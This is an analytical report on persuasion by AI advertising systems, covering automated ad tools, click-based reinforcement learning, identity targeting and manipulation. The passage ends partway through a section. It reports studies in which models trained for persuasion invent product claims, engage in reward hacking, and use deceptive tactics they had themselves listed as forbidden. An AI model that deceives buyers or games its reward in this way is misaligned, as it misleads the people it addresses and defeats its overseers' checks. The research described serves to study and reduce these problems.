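# The ethics of persuasion by AI advertising systems: identity, cultural commitments and manipulation

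## What AI advertising systems do and what is ethically at issue

AI advertising is the use of machine-learning software to write advertisements, choose who sees them and recommend products in conversation. Advertisers tested slogans and bought lists of likely customers long before this software existed. The large platforms now sell tools that automate most of this work. An advertiser supplies a product, a budget and a goal, and the platform's models produce pictures and wording, find an audience and adjust both as people respond. This report uses the term *persuasion system* for any software that produces or selects messages and changes according to how well those messages alter what people do.

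Every advertisement tries to change what people want or do for the benefit of whoever paid for it. Most people accept this within limits, but people disagreed about those limits well before AI. AI advertising systems make the disagreement more pressing because they find by trial what works on particular people. This may be showing a person a flattering picture of who they are, or pushing them to break a religious rule they mean to keep.

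### Three forms of AI advertising

The simplest use of AI in advertising is to generate material. Meta's guide *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* describes the automatic editing tools that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers. The tools can create new backgrounds for a product photograph, extend a picture beyond its edges, add stickers that prompt viewers to click, and dub an English voice-over into Spanish in a voice like the original speaker's. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) covers a newer Meta tool that turns one video into several by changing its length, sound, captions or closing scene.

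Making many versions of an advertisement is useful only if different people see different ones. Personalisation means changing a message to suit what the sender knows or infers about the recipient. Meta's background tool delivers the version the audience is most likely to respond to, and another tool picks the product description based on what each viewer is likely to engage with. An advertisement can even be tailored to a single question. In May 2026 Google gave the example of someone who asks how to make a house smell like a spa or a rainy forest. Gemini, Google's language model, then builds an advertisement for that search and highlights the features that match it.

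Product recommendations in conversation are the newest form. When AI Mode, Google's conversational search, lists suggestions such as language apps for a trip, the list can include a paid entry labelled "Sponsored". Google is also testing advertisements in which a prospective customer can type a question and get an answer drawn from the advertiser's website, according to PPC Land's *google marketing live 2026 every announcement that actually matters*. OpenAI places labelled advertisements in ChatGPT, and its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. A sponsored agent combines all three forms, since it generates its text, fits it to the person's questions and recommends a product.

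### One advertisement from brief to retraining

Take an invented furniture shop that wants to sell a sofa on credit, with interest, to people on Facebook and Instagram.

The shop's manager starts by providing a brief with a photograph, a web address, a budget and a goal, such as completed purchases. The brief can be very short. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that advertisers need only provide context and guidance to use a set of tools Meta announced in June 2026. People have the most say at this stage, when they choose the product, the credit terms and the result the shop will pay for.

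Software then generates the variants. One shows the sofa in a bare loft, another in a family room full of guests. Whether anyone at the shop looks at them depends on how it buys the advertising. An advertiser who uses Meta's programming interface must create any advertisement with AI-generated features in a paused state, preview it, and then activate it. This check is limited, because activation is a single request that a script can send as easily as a person can. For a dubbed video, the preview covers only the first six seconds of translated speech. Meta's software produces the rest after publication, and the advertiser cannot edit it. If the original voice-over explains the interest rate at second twenty, nobody at the shop will have heard the Spanish version of that explanation before the advertisement is published.

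In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026), Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing says that several of Meta's AI changes apply unless the advertiser opts out, and that some affect advertisements launched before the feature existed. According to Meta's guide, however, developers switch on most features one by one. The two accounts may concern different ways of buying advertisements, but an advertiser that relies on the defaults may not have approved every picture that runs under its name.

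In standard set-ups, the software then chooses the audience by default, though the advertiser can switch this off. If the manager enters an age range of 25 to 35, the software may still look for people outside it. According to Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, the limits that hold are location, minimum age, language and any lists of people whom the advertiser has excluded. The minimum age can be set no higher than 25, and the upper limit stays at 65. A shop that wanted to avoid advertising interest-bearing credit to people whose religion forbids it would have no setting for this unless it already had a list of such people.

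Each time someone opens the app, software compares the competing advertisements and shows one, with no person involved. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction among advertisers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels*, advertisers who buy through outside firms upload their advertisements and set bids and spending limits, while OpenAI still controls selection and placement.

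The platform records whether the recipient clicks, buys or scrolls past, and uses these records to choose later advertisements. Jon Loomer's practitioner's guide, *How Advantage+ Audience Works*, lists visits to the advertiser's website, past purchases and engagement with earlier advertisements among the data Meta's systems constantly learn from. Engineers at the platform decide what counts as success in this retraining, but nobody decides what the software should infer from a given click. If an advertisement showing a room full of guests sells more sofas to some group of people, the system will show that group more such advertisements, even if no one at the shop or at Meta has ever thought that an appeal to hospitality works on them.

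### How far automation has gone

Meta aimed to let businesses use AI to create and target entire campaigns by the end of 2026, starting from a product image and a budget, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*. EMARKETER quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that once a business states its objective and its price, "then we just deliver as many results as we can". The tools available in June 2026 come close to that. Google (2026) describes a similar goal, having AI handle the execution of campaigns, as now within reach.

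In some formats, advertisers can no longer write their own advertisements. Practical Ecommerce notes that businesses cannot create the AI Mode formats themselves, because Google generates them from information the businesses submit. When Gemini writes the text for one person's search, presumably nobody at the business has read it before that person does. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI has taken the authority to rewrite an advertisement's headlines, resize its images, translate its text and change the page it links to. More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

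Meta's *Ads MCP Server* documents a connection that lets an outside AI agent create and edit campaigns and run A/B tests, which show two versions to comparable groups and compare the results. An advertiser could choose the product and budget and leave everything else, including the campaign manager's work, to such an agent.

The platforms' own pages are good evidence of what their software can do, but not of how advertisers use it. Gray reports that some agencies switch Meta's tools off. Still, by late 2026 a business on the largest platforms can let software generate its ads, choose the audience, display the ads and learn from the results, and the default settings often favor this. People reliably keep the choice of product, goal and budget, a few hard limits on the audience, and a veto, which they might not use.

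### The terms of the argument

*Persuasion* is any attempt, legitimate or not, to change beliefs, desires or choices through communication. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word in a similarly wide sense, for influence that a person can at least in theory resist. They include rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. A clear example is an advertisement that states the price of a sofa and the interest rate and total cost of the loan to buy it.

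*Coercion* leaves the person no acceptable way to refuse. It is rare in advertising, but a lender would come close by telling a customer in arrears that it will repossess her furniture tomorrow unless she takes out a larger loan. *Deception* means causing a false belief, as when a shop advertises "no interest" but charges the same amount as a fee.

As a working definition, *manipulation* is influence that is neither open rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think is wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues describe it as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or using misrepresentation, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They count deception as one kind of manipulation, but manipulation does not require a falsehood. Suppose a man writes online that nobody visits him any more, and a minute later he sees an advertisement for a sofa on credit, with the line that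 friends come where there is room to sit. The line may be true, but if it works, it does so by exploiting his loneliness when he is least able to think about a loan.

The man could lose some of his *autonomy*, the ability to govern one's choices by one's own reasons and desires. A buyer who compares three loans and takes the sofa because she has wanted one for years is exercising autonomy. *Identity* is the set of traits, roles and group memberships that a person uses to understand who they are. "For mothers who put family first" is an identity appeal because it presents the purchase as fitting, or proving, who the buyer is.

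A *cultural commitment* is a norm or value that a person holds as a member of a religion, people or community and treats as more than a matter of taste. For example, a Muslim customer who believes that her religion forbids interest will rule out a furniture shop's credit offer, however much she likes the sofa. When she scrolls past the advertisement, the system records the same response as it would for someone who dislikes the sofa's colour.

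Manipulation is the most disputed of these terms. Many authors hold that manipulation is always hidden from its victim, but Klenk (2024) rejects that view in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, partly because "hidden" can mean several things. If a message is manipulative whenever its recipient does not know how it came about, then every unlabelled AI-written advertisement is manipulative, including the one with the honest loan table. The definition also matters in practice, since engineers trying to build a non-manipulative system will build different systems under different definitions.

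Even with a good definition, some cases would be hard to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are difficult to separate in practice, and they give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. They also distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Honest reasons can lead to a bad purchase if the buyer lacks an important fact. On many accounts, a shop that manipulates a buyer has wronged him even if he is happy with the purchase.

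### What a human copywriter does differently

Much of this would also be true if a person had written every word. Copywriters study their audience, flatter it and keep the lines that sell. They also have the same incentives. Klenk observes that wherever effective influence is rewarded, there is a strong temptation to move from rational persuasion to manipulation, and gives marketing as one example. A false statement about interest is just as false when a person writes it, and the shop is still the party that wanted the sale.

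The most obvious difference between AI and human advertising is scale. A copywriter produces a handful of versions, which colleagues and the client read. Nobody reads the output of a system that writes for millions of encounters, and El-Sayed and colleagues treat this lack of human review as a reason for precaution. Good salespeople already tailor their message to each customer, but they serve one customer at a time and forget most of them, while a persuasion system can tailor messages to many people at once and keeps the records.

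An AI advertising system also keeps learning. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that software can adjust its approach to each reply in a conversation, and that a long exchange lets it influence a person in steps too small to notice. Their argument concerns text-based chatbots, so it applies more directly to a sponsored agent than to a picture in a feed, where the system learns from many viewers over many days.

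A persuasion system may also differ from a copywriter in intention. A copywriter who aims the line about friends at a lonely man does so knowingly. The system may arrive at the same match by trial and error, with no evident intention, while the manager meant only to sell sofas and the engineers meant only to increase purchases. Under a definition of manipulation that requires intent, perhaps no one manipulated the man, although the advertisement affected him in the same way. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this result by defining manipulative AI output in terms of its likely effect on the recipient's decision.

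### The questions at stake

One ethical question is whether a system that maximises response can respect people's identities and cultural commitments. Respecting the Muslim customer's rule will sometimes lose the shop a sale, and a system designed only to maximise sales has no reason to forgo one unless somebody builds in that limit. The system might also learn to leave her alone because she never buys. Part of the question is whether that would be respect or only a coincidence that lasts until some message does persuade her.

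The false "no interest" claim is manipulative and the loan table is not. The room full of guests is harder to classify. It contains no lie, and a person who values hospitality may be glad to see it, but the system shows it to her because it raised sales among people like her.

Two kinds of ethical theory may help to decide such cases. Under a theory that judges by consequences, what matters is whether buyers end up better or worse off, counting both the sofa and the debt. Under a theory based on respect for persons, some methods are wrong even when the buyer is pleased. The same advertisement may be wrong under both theories, for different reasons, or under only one, in which case the shop and the platform need to know which theory to follow.

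## How a system learns which advertisements persuade

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who all work or have worked for Meta, describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how the company trained a language model called AdLlama to write advertisements that get more clicks. AdLlama was part of Text Generation, a feature of the software advertisers use to set up campaigns. The advertiser types a text, the model offers variations, and she picks up to five versions to run. She can also edit or ignore the suggestions.

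Meta launched the feature in November 2023 with a model trained only to imitate examples. A larger language model, and later paid writers, had produced the examples by rewriting real advertisements to follow instructions such as "make actionable" or "empathize". This training taught the model what advertisements sound like, but not which ones work. Jiang and colleagues supplied that information with a method they call *reinforcement learning with performance feedback*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more outputs that earn a high score. Here the score comes from the *click-through rate*, the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by the number of times people saw it.

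### Turning clicks into a score

Long before Text Generation, many advertisers wrote several texts for one advertisement and used Meta's software to test them. The picture, title and target audience stayed the same, so Jiang and colleagues attribute any difference in click-through rate to the wording. They kept English texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times, formed about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as preferred. The attribution is weaker if the software also influenced who saw which text, because the two texts may then have reached different kinds of people.

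From these pairs the engineers trained a *reward model*, which reads a text and gives it a number. Suppose the furniture shop has run two texts for its sofa: A, "Room for the whole family", and B, "Solid oak frame, delivered in a week". The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way of ranking things from pairwise contests, turns the two scores into a probability that A gets the higher click-through rate:

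P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.8, the difference is 0.4 and the probability is about 60%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 1.2 on its own does not measure how good an advertisement is. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) notes about a similar system that only differences between the scores are meaningful.

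During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the actual winner. If A did get more clicks per view, the penalty is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. If B did, it is −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and the larger penalty causes a larger shift in the scores, towards B. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

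The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chance variation in the click data probably explains part of why its accuracy wasn't higher. A text that 3% of viewers would click in the long run can easily get a click rate anywhere from 2.3% to 3.7% over 2,000 views, so some of the "winners" in the data won by luck. Even a small improvement over guessing still adds up over a very large number of advertisements.

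### Training the writer against the score

AdLlama started as a copy of the imitation model. Given an advertiser's text x, it writes a new version y, and training adjusts it to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(new model, old model) − α · length(y)

The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the new text. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far AdLlama's probabilities for what to write have moved from those of the imitation model. This term discourages AdLlama from using odd phrasing that the reward model overrates. The length term counts the words and word fragments in the text, and Jiang and colleagues added it because AdLlama tended to write too much. The numbers β and α set how heavily divergence and length are penalized.

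As an invented example, suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A long, gushing text has a reward of 1.6, a divergence of 5 and a length of 60, so its total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. A plainer text has a reward of 1.2, a divergence of 1 and a length of 30, so its total is 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Training favours the plainer text, although the reward model predicts that it will get fewer clicks.

No term in this objective compares the text with the product. The KL term gives some indirect protection against false claims, since a model that stays close to honest examples will tend to produce honest text, but it penalizes departures from the old style just as much when they are true as when they are false.

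Jiang and colleagues found that after a certain number of training steps, the reward kept rising while the writing got worse, becoming irrelevant or repetitive. This is a familiar problem with this kind of training, called *reward hacking*, in which the writing model begins to exploit errors in the reward model. The team monitored the training with another reward model, built from different data, and asked a few people which texts they preferred. They used these checks to choose which version of AdLlama to release. The checks work for text that reads badly, but a fluent text with a misleading claim about interest could pass, because readers may like it and it may well attract clicks.

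AdLlama went through only one round of this training, using records of advertisements that people had written, and did not learn from the results of its own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeated rounds as a next step, since a model could then try kinds of wording that no advertiser had used.

### The field test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 17,217 advertisers in the United States access to AdLlama and 17,632 access to an improved imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the other group. A gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the models were equally good (p = 0.0296).

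The 6.7% gain is relative. The click-through rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks for every thousand views. That is worth a lot of money on a platform of Facebook's size, where Jiang and colleagues point out that even small improvements are hard to achieve. But the estimate is imprecise. The standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%.

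Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average instead of 16.8), while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The increase also makes the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's delivery software favours whichever variation performs best, and some of the extra clicks may come from giving it more texts to choose from. The analysis covers clicks, views, and the numbers of advertisements and variations, so it cannot show whether anyone bought more or whether the texts were accurate.

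### What Meta has deployed since

Jiang and colleagues built AdLlama on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model by the standards of late 2026. Meta's tools have changed a lot since the test. According to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026), Meta's marketing chief says more than 8 million advertisers use its generative tools. In June 2026 Meta announced that text generation would extend to the words inside pictures and would use the results of past advertisements to suggest new angles. It was also testing a tool that shows a business which of its advertisements work and why, generates new ones from that analysis, and then repeats the process.

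That resembles the loop that Jiang and colleagues proposed, although it is not clear whether Meta retrains the underlying model on the results or only gives them to it as context. It is also not clear which language model now writes the text.

Meta has also changed how it matches advertisements to people. Meta (2025) trains GEM, its model for recommending advertisements, on how people respond to advertisements and ordinary posts, and on details such as age and location. ContentGrip's *Meta AI ad gains meet a bigger infrastructure bill* describes a newer recommender that uses language models to analyze an advertisement's content and a user's preferences together. AdLlama's training did not include such information about the viewer.

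### What a click leaves out

In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues call the click-through rate a proxy for the true goal, which is purchases per view. A *proxy* is something easy to count that stands in for what one cares about. They used clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate much noisier.

For the buyer, a purchase is also a proxy. The shop wants the sale, while the buyer wants an affordable sofa she will be glad to own. Suppose three people click on the shop's advertisement. One needs a sofa and wants to see the price. The lonely man clicks because of the line about friends. The Muslim customer sees a room full of guests, thinks of her mother's house and buys the sofa on credit. That evening she is ashamed of breaking a rule she meant to keep.

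The reward r(x, y) depends only on the advertiser's original text, x, and the new version, y. It leaves out who the viewer was, why they clicked and what happened afterwards. If a line about oak frames and a line about loneliness draw the same number of clicks, training does not favor the one about oak frames.

Counting purchases instead of clicks would filter out people who click by mistake or out of idle curiosity. It would not help the lonely man if he buys, and it would record a purchase that broke the Muslim customer's rule as a success. Both effects can occur without anyone at Meta or the shop intending them. Whether such unintended effects amount to manipulation is disputed, and a later section discusses this.

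### Moloch's Bargain

None of this shows that training on audience response makes a model less honest. El and Zou (2025) tested that directly in *Moloch's Bargain*, with experiments in sales, elections and social media. The sales experiment is the closest to advertising.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. They instructed the models to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". Twenty customers, all simulated by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, read both pitches in each pair, commented on them and chose one. The customers had short biographies, many apparently taken from films, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

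El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to write more like the pitch that most customers chose. *Text feedback* also trains it to predict what the customers said about each pitch. El and Zou measured deception by having another model, gpt-4o, judge whether each pitch involved conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. People who checked twenty of its judgments on sales pitches agreed with eighteen.

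| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise these results as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Llama won about 56% of its contests, 6.3 percentage points more than the 50% expected from equal rivals. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, a relative increase of 14.0% but only about three more in every thousand pitches. The two headline figures come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, the 6.3-point gain came with 5.7% more deception, and with text feedback, a 5.9-point gain came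 with 14.0% more.

The 14.0% increase is not very reliable either. El and Zou had gpt-4o score each set of pitches three times. In two of the three rounds, it flagged the same share of pitches, 2.54%, for the trained and untrained models, so the whole increase comes from the remaining round. Qwen fits the paper's title poorly, because its pitches became more deceptive while its sales hardly improved.

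A repeat of the experiment gives better evidence. Its simulated customers had an age, income and education instead of a biography. Text feedback raised Llama's rate of flagged pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%, and the rate in every scoring round after training was higher than in any round before it. The average rate of deception in sales rose in all eight combinations of customer type, model and training method. This is fairly convincing evidence that training increases deception in sales, but not of the size of the increase.

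In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material. After rejection fine-tuning the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description. Simulated customers never receive the product, so they cannot discover that a claim about it is false. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognise invented claims and punish the seller. They asked 38 people to compare pitches for 49 products, and these people preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to humans, but nobody in the test spent money or received a product.

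No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, with one model acting as prosecutor and another as juror. The prosecutor could use only a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were much easier to identify than in a sales pitch. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the change in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

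After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, the models invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. They also invented more claims in a task they had not trained on, in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. These effects are much larger than those El and Zou found, perhaps because the training rewarded each shift in belief directly and the juror was hard to convince. False claims were nearly universal with a neutral juror and even more common with the stubborn one.

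Wei, Desai and colleagues asked the models whether claims the models had invented were supported by the evidence, and found that training made their answers less accurate. So some of the invented claims were not deliberate lies, in the sense of statements the model could recognise as false. An advertiser who asks a persuasion system to check its own copy may therefore get a confident but mistaken answer.

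### The case for clicks

Training on clicks has a reasonable defence. People mostly click on things that interest them, and a shop that pays for each click loses money when a misleading advertisement attracts people who leave as soon as they see the real price. On this view, training on clicks rewards relevance, and the easiest way to make an advertisement relevant is to tell people truthfully about something they want.

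Some of the evidence supports this. Wei, Desai and colleagues found that logical argument was among the tactics associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. In El and Zou's social media experiment, Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after training than before. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best commercial evidence, from a system that writes advertisement descriptions for the Chinese search company Baidu. The system's descriptions were much more faithful to the advertiser's web page than those of Baidu's previous model, with practically the same predicted click-through rate.

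False claims can also persuade. In the Old Bailey trials, misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in belief. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), also at Baidu, found the same problem in advertising. They trained one version of their model with rewards only for length and format, and another with an added reward for predicted conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. With the added reward, the predicted conversion rate rose from 0.128% to 0.450%, but a score for correctness, relevance and the absence of risky claims fell from 0.881 to 0.658.

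Honest, relevant advertisements can win clicks, but a system trained on clicks will use them only where they are the most effective option it finds. That is more likely in search, where a person has said what she is looking for and can check the answer against it, than in a feed, where the advertisement has to create the interest. The defence also does little to address the Muslim customer's case, since she was interested in the sofa and every word of the advertisement may have been true.

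### Putting honesty and satisfaction into the objective

Engineers can change the objective if it is the problem. Jiang and colleagues mention several things that future versions of AdLlama might weigh alongside clicks, including creativity, the advertiser's instructions about tone and the variety of advertisements on the platform, but accuracy is not among them.

The easiest remedy is to keep the training objective and tell the model to be truthful. El and Zou's models had such an instruction and still became less truthful. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that telling models to be truthful made some of them more deceptive in a task about nutrition advice. Wei, Desai and colleagues gave their prosecutor models definitions of the forbidden tactics and, in some versions, first trained them on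 examples without those tactics. Both measures helped at the start, but most of the benefit wore off as the models trained for persuasion. In some cases, a model listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

Penalties inside the reward work better. Wei, Desai and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic that a judging model detected. A prosecutor facing a stubborn juror, whose belief starts at 0.1, can gain at most 0.9, so three forbidden tactics cancel even a complete success. The penalties cut the number of these tactics by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its earlier training. They reduced pressure tactics more than distortions of fact, which is discouraging for advertising, where distortion is the more common worry. The models also became less persuasive than those trained without penalties. Because the same judging model imposed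 the penalties and counted the remaining tactics, some of the apparent reduction may be tactics it missed.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off at Baidu. Adding a reward for varied wording lowered the predicted conversion rate from 0.450% to 0.320%. When they also rewarded correctness and compliance, the quality score recovered to 0.935, but the predicted conversion rate fell again, to 0.184%. In live use, the finished system still raised conversions by 9.19% relative to an older production model, and 94% of its texts passed the platform's compliance checks, up from 73%. But a competitor willing to sacrifice honesty would have had a reason to leave out the rewards for correctness and compliance, because adding them lowered predicted conversions.

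The *Interactor* result suggests that how much accuracy is lost depends on how engineers give the feedback. A judging model compares each draft with the advertiser's page and writes an explanation of any errors. One draft for an electric piano offered free shipping, which the page did not mention. The judging model flagged this, and the next draft omitted the claim. The share of descriptions consistent with the page reached 87%, compared with 73% for a model that had the same rewards but wrote only one draft. When Wei, Wu and colleagues kept the repeated drafts but removed the explanations, the share fell to 71%.

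If Wei, Wu and colleagues list the reward's weights in the same order as the terms of their formula, consistency with the page is worth 2 points and the predicted click-through rate is multiplied by five. An unsupported claim would then have to raise the predicted rate by 40 percentage points to make up for the lost consistency points, and the average rate was only about 12%. Even with such a large penalty, more than a quarter of the descriptions were inconsistent with the page until the model received written feedback on its errors.

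Baidu has used the system for most of its search advertising traffic since late May 2026. In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers, advertising revenue rose by 0.74%. However, a description can be faithful to the advertiser's page and still be false. If the furniture shop's page makes the false "no interest" claim, a description that repeats it gets full marks for faithfulness.

Another remedy is to reward results that take longer to appear. As a safety check, Wei, Wu and colleagues tracked the number of daily users and the *lifetime value* of each user, which is roughly what the company expects to earn from that person over time. They found no significant change in either, and they did not train the system on these measures. Both also measure what users are worth to Baidu, so a person who keeps coming back and using credit to buy things he cannot afford has a high lifetime value.

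Regret surveys come closer to measuring what matters to the buyer. A platform could ask a sample of customers a month after the purchase whether they would make the same choice again, train a second reward model to predict their answers, and add its score to the objective. None of the systems described here does this, so they provide no evidence on whether it would work. The data would be scarce, since only buyers can answer and few of them will, and Jiang and colleagues had already rejected purchases as too sparse to train on. People also talk themselves into liking what they have bought, so a model trained on their answers might learn to write advertisements that make buyers feel good about a bad loan.

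A survey would record the Muslim customer's regret only if she received it and was willing to explain her regret. Even then, one answer expressing regret among hundreds of satisfied ones would hardly change the average. This is one reason to treat some commitments as fixed limits instead of treating their violation as a harm to be weighed against benefits, a proposal discussed in a later section.

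## How a system represents a buyer's identity and culture

A persuasion system can treat a customer's rule against interest as a fixed limit only if it represents the fact that this customer keeps the rule. Often it doesn't, and instead works with a few facts people have stated, patterns in what they click, and sometimes a short description in a prompt, such as "women aged 25–44".

### Stated facts, inferred traits and labels

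Stated facts include the age on an account, the language a person writes in and what she types into a search box. They are usually accurate but few. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether demographic words change how a model matches advertisements to searches. The study had to use invented searches because people rarely mention such traits in real ones.

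Wang, Xu and colleagues paired the searches "Jobs for female" and "Jobs for male" with the same engineering recruitment advertisement, and added "Jobs for women" to check how much wording alone mattered. Some of the comparisons followed common stereotypes, particularly about gender and occupation. When they translated searches and advertisements from English into Chinese or Finnish, the ratings from both GPT-4o and a smaller model trained for the task also changed, although the content was the same.

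Most of a platform's data about a person comes from their behaviour. Recommendation software commonly represents each person and each advertisement as long lists of numbers, all the same length. To predict a person's response to an advertisement, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In an invented example with two numbers per list, a customer has (0.9, −0.2), a picture of a sofa in a family room has (0.8, 0.1), and a picture of a bare loft has (0.1, 0.7). The family room scores 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 and the loft scores 0.09 − 0.14 = −0.05, so the system shows her the family room.

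These numbers have no labels. The first might correlate with having children, being religious, having immigrated recently, or some mixture of the three. The software can therefore treat members of a religion alike without storing anyone's religion, and a search of the database for the word "Muslim" would return no results.

A platform can also infer a named trait, which is called *profiling*, but the result is unreliable for small groups. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people in a city avoid interest for religious reasons. A classifier recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 45 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so two thirds of the people it labels do not keep the rule. (Some laws restrict profiling by religion or ethnicity, as a later section explains.)

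Language models have made a cruder method practical, in which an advertiser names a group in the prompt and asks for a message that suits it. The group label is the only information the model has about the recipient, so it fills in the rest from its training data on such people.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose the furniture shop labels three customers "Muslim". One refuses every loan with interest. Another believes that the prohibition covers exploitative lending but not an ordinary bank loan, and has a mortgage. The third has a Muslim father and a Catholic mother, fasts during Ramadan when she visits her father, and has never thought about the matter. The shop uses the label to predict that all three object to loans with interest, and is wrong about two of them.

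The shop could distinguish these customers better by their clicks, because the first would never follow a credit offer and the others might. But a click history doesn't show the commitment behind that behavior. A label can record the commitment, though the shop may apply it to the wrong customers. The shop would have to ask a customer to find out whether that customer holds the commitment.

A language model is a poor substitute for a real buyer. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented the groups and understated the differences within them, probably partly because a model trained to produce likely text tends to give the typical member's answer every time, even though some members would disagree with it. The four models are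 now old, but the paper argues that newer ones trained in the same way will have the same problem. If so, a system that practises on simulated customers, as El and Zou's did, would learn to persuade a group more uniform than the real one.

### Messages written for named groups

*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) is the most detailed audit of what models write when they have only a label. The messages it audits promote either fossil fuels or clean energy, so they are closer to political campaigning than to consumer advertising, where Islam says the biases could differ in size and form.

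GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote messages of about 50 words for men or women in four age groups. In the basic version, the prompt gave only sex, age group and one of two positions to promote, so each model wrote 16 messages, for a total of 48. The fuller version added one of five American regions and a theme such as patriotism or the economy, which produced 440 messages per model and 1,320 in total.

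Islam compared vocabulary with an *odds ratio*. The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times other words occur in its place. Dividing the odds in messages to men by the odds in messages to women gives a number above 1 if the word is more typical of messages to men. The paper's example is "driven", which appears 25 times among 500 adjectives addressed to men and 10 times among 600 addressed to women. Adding 1 to each count, so that a zero never causes trouble, gives

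(26 / 476) ÷ (11 / 591) = 0.0546 ÷ 0.0186 = 2.93

The paper prints 2.47, which its own figures do not support. The slip is in an illustration and does not affect the results.

In the bare messages, all three models used words for assertiveness and ambition more for men, with odds ratios of 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama and 4.20 for Mistral. Each ratio is based on only eight messages to men and eight to women. In the fuller set of several hundred messages, GPT-4o's most typical nouns for men included "trailblazer", "adventure" and "innovator", and those for women included "comfort", "home" and "tradition". The women's list also included "turtle", which suggests that the results are still noisy even with that many messages.

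To measure how forcefully a message is worded, Islam built the *Persuasion Bias Index*, or PBI:

PBI = A + M + 0.1 × (number of commands)

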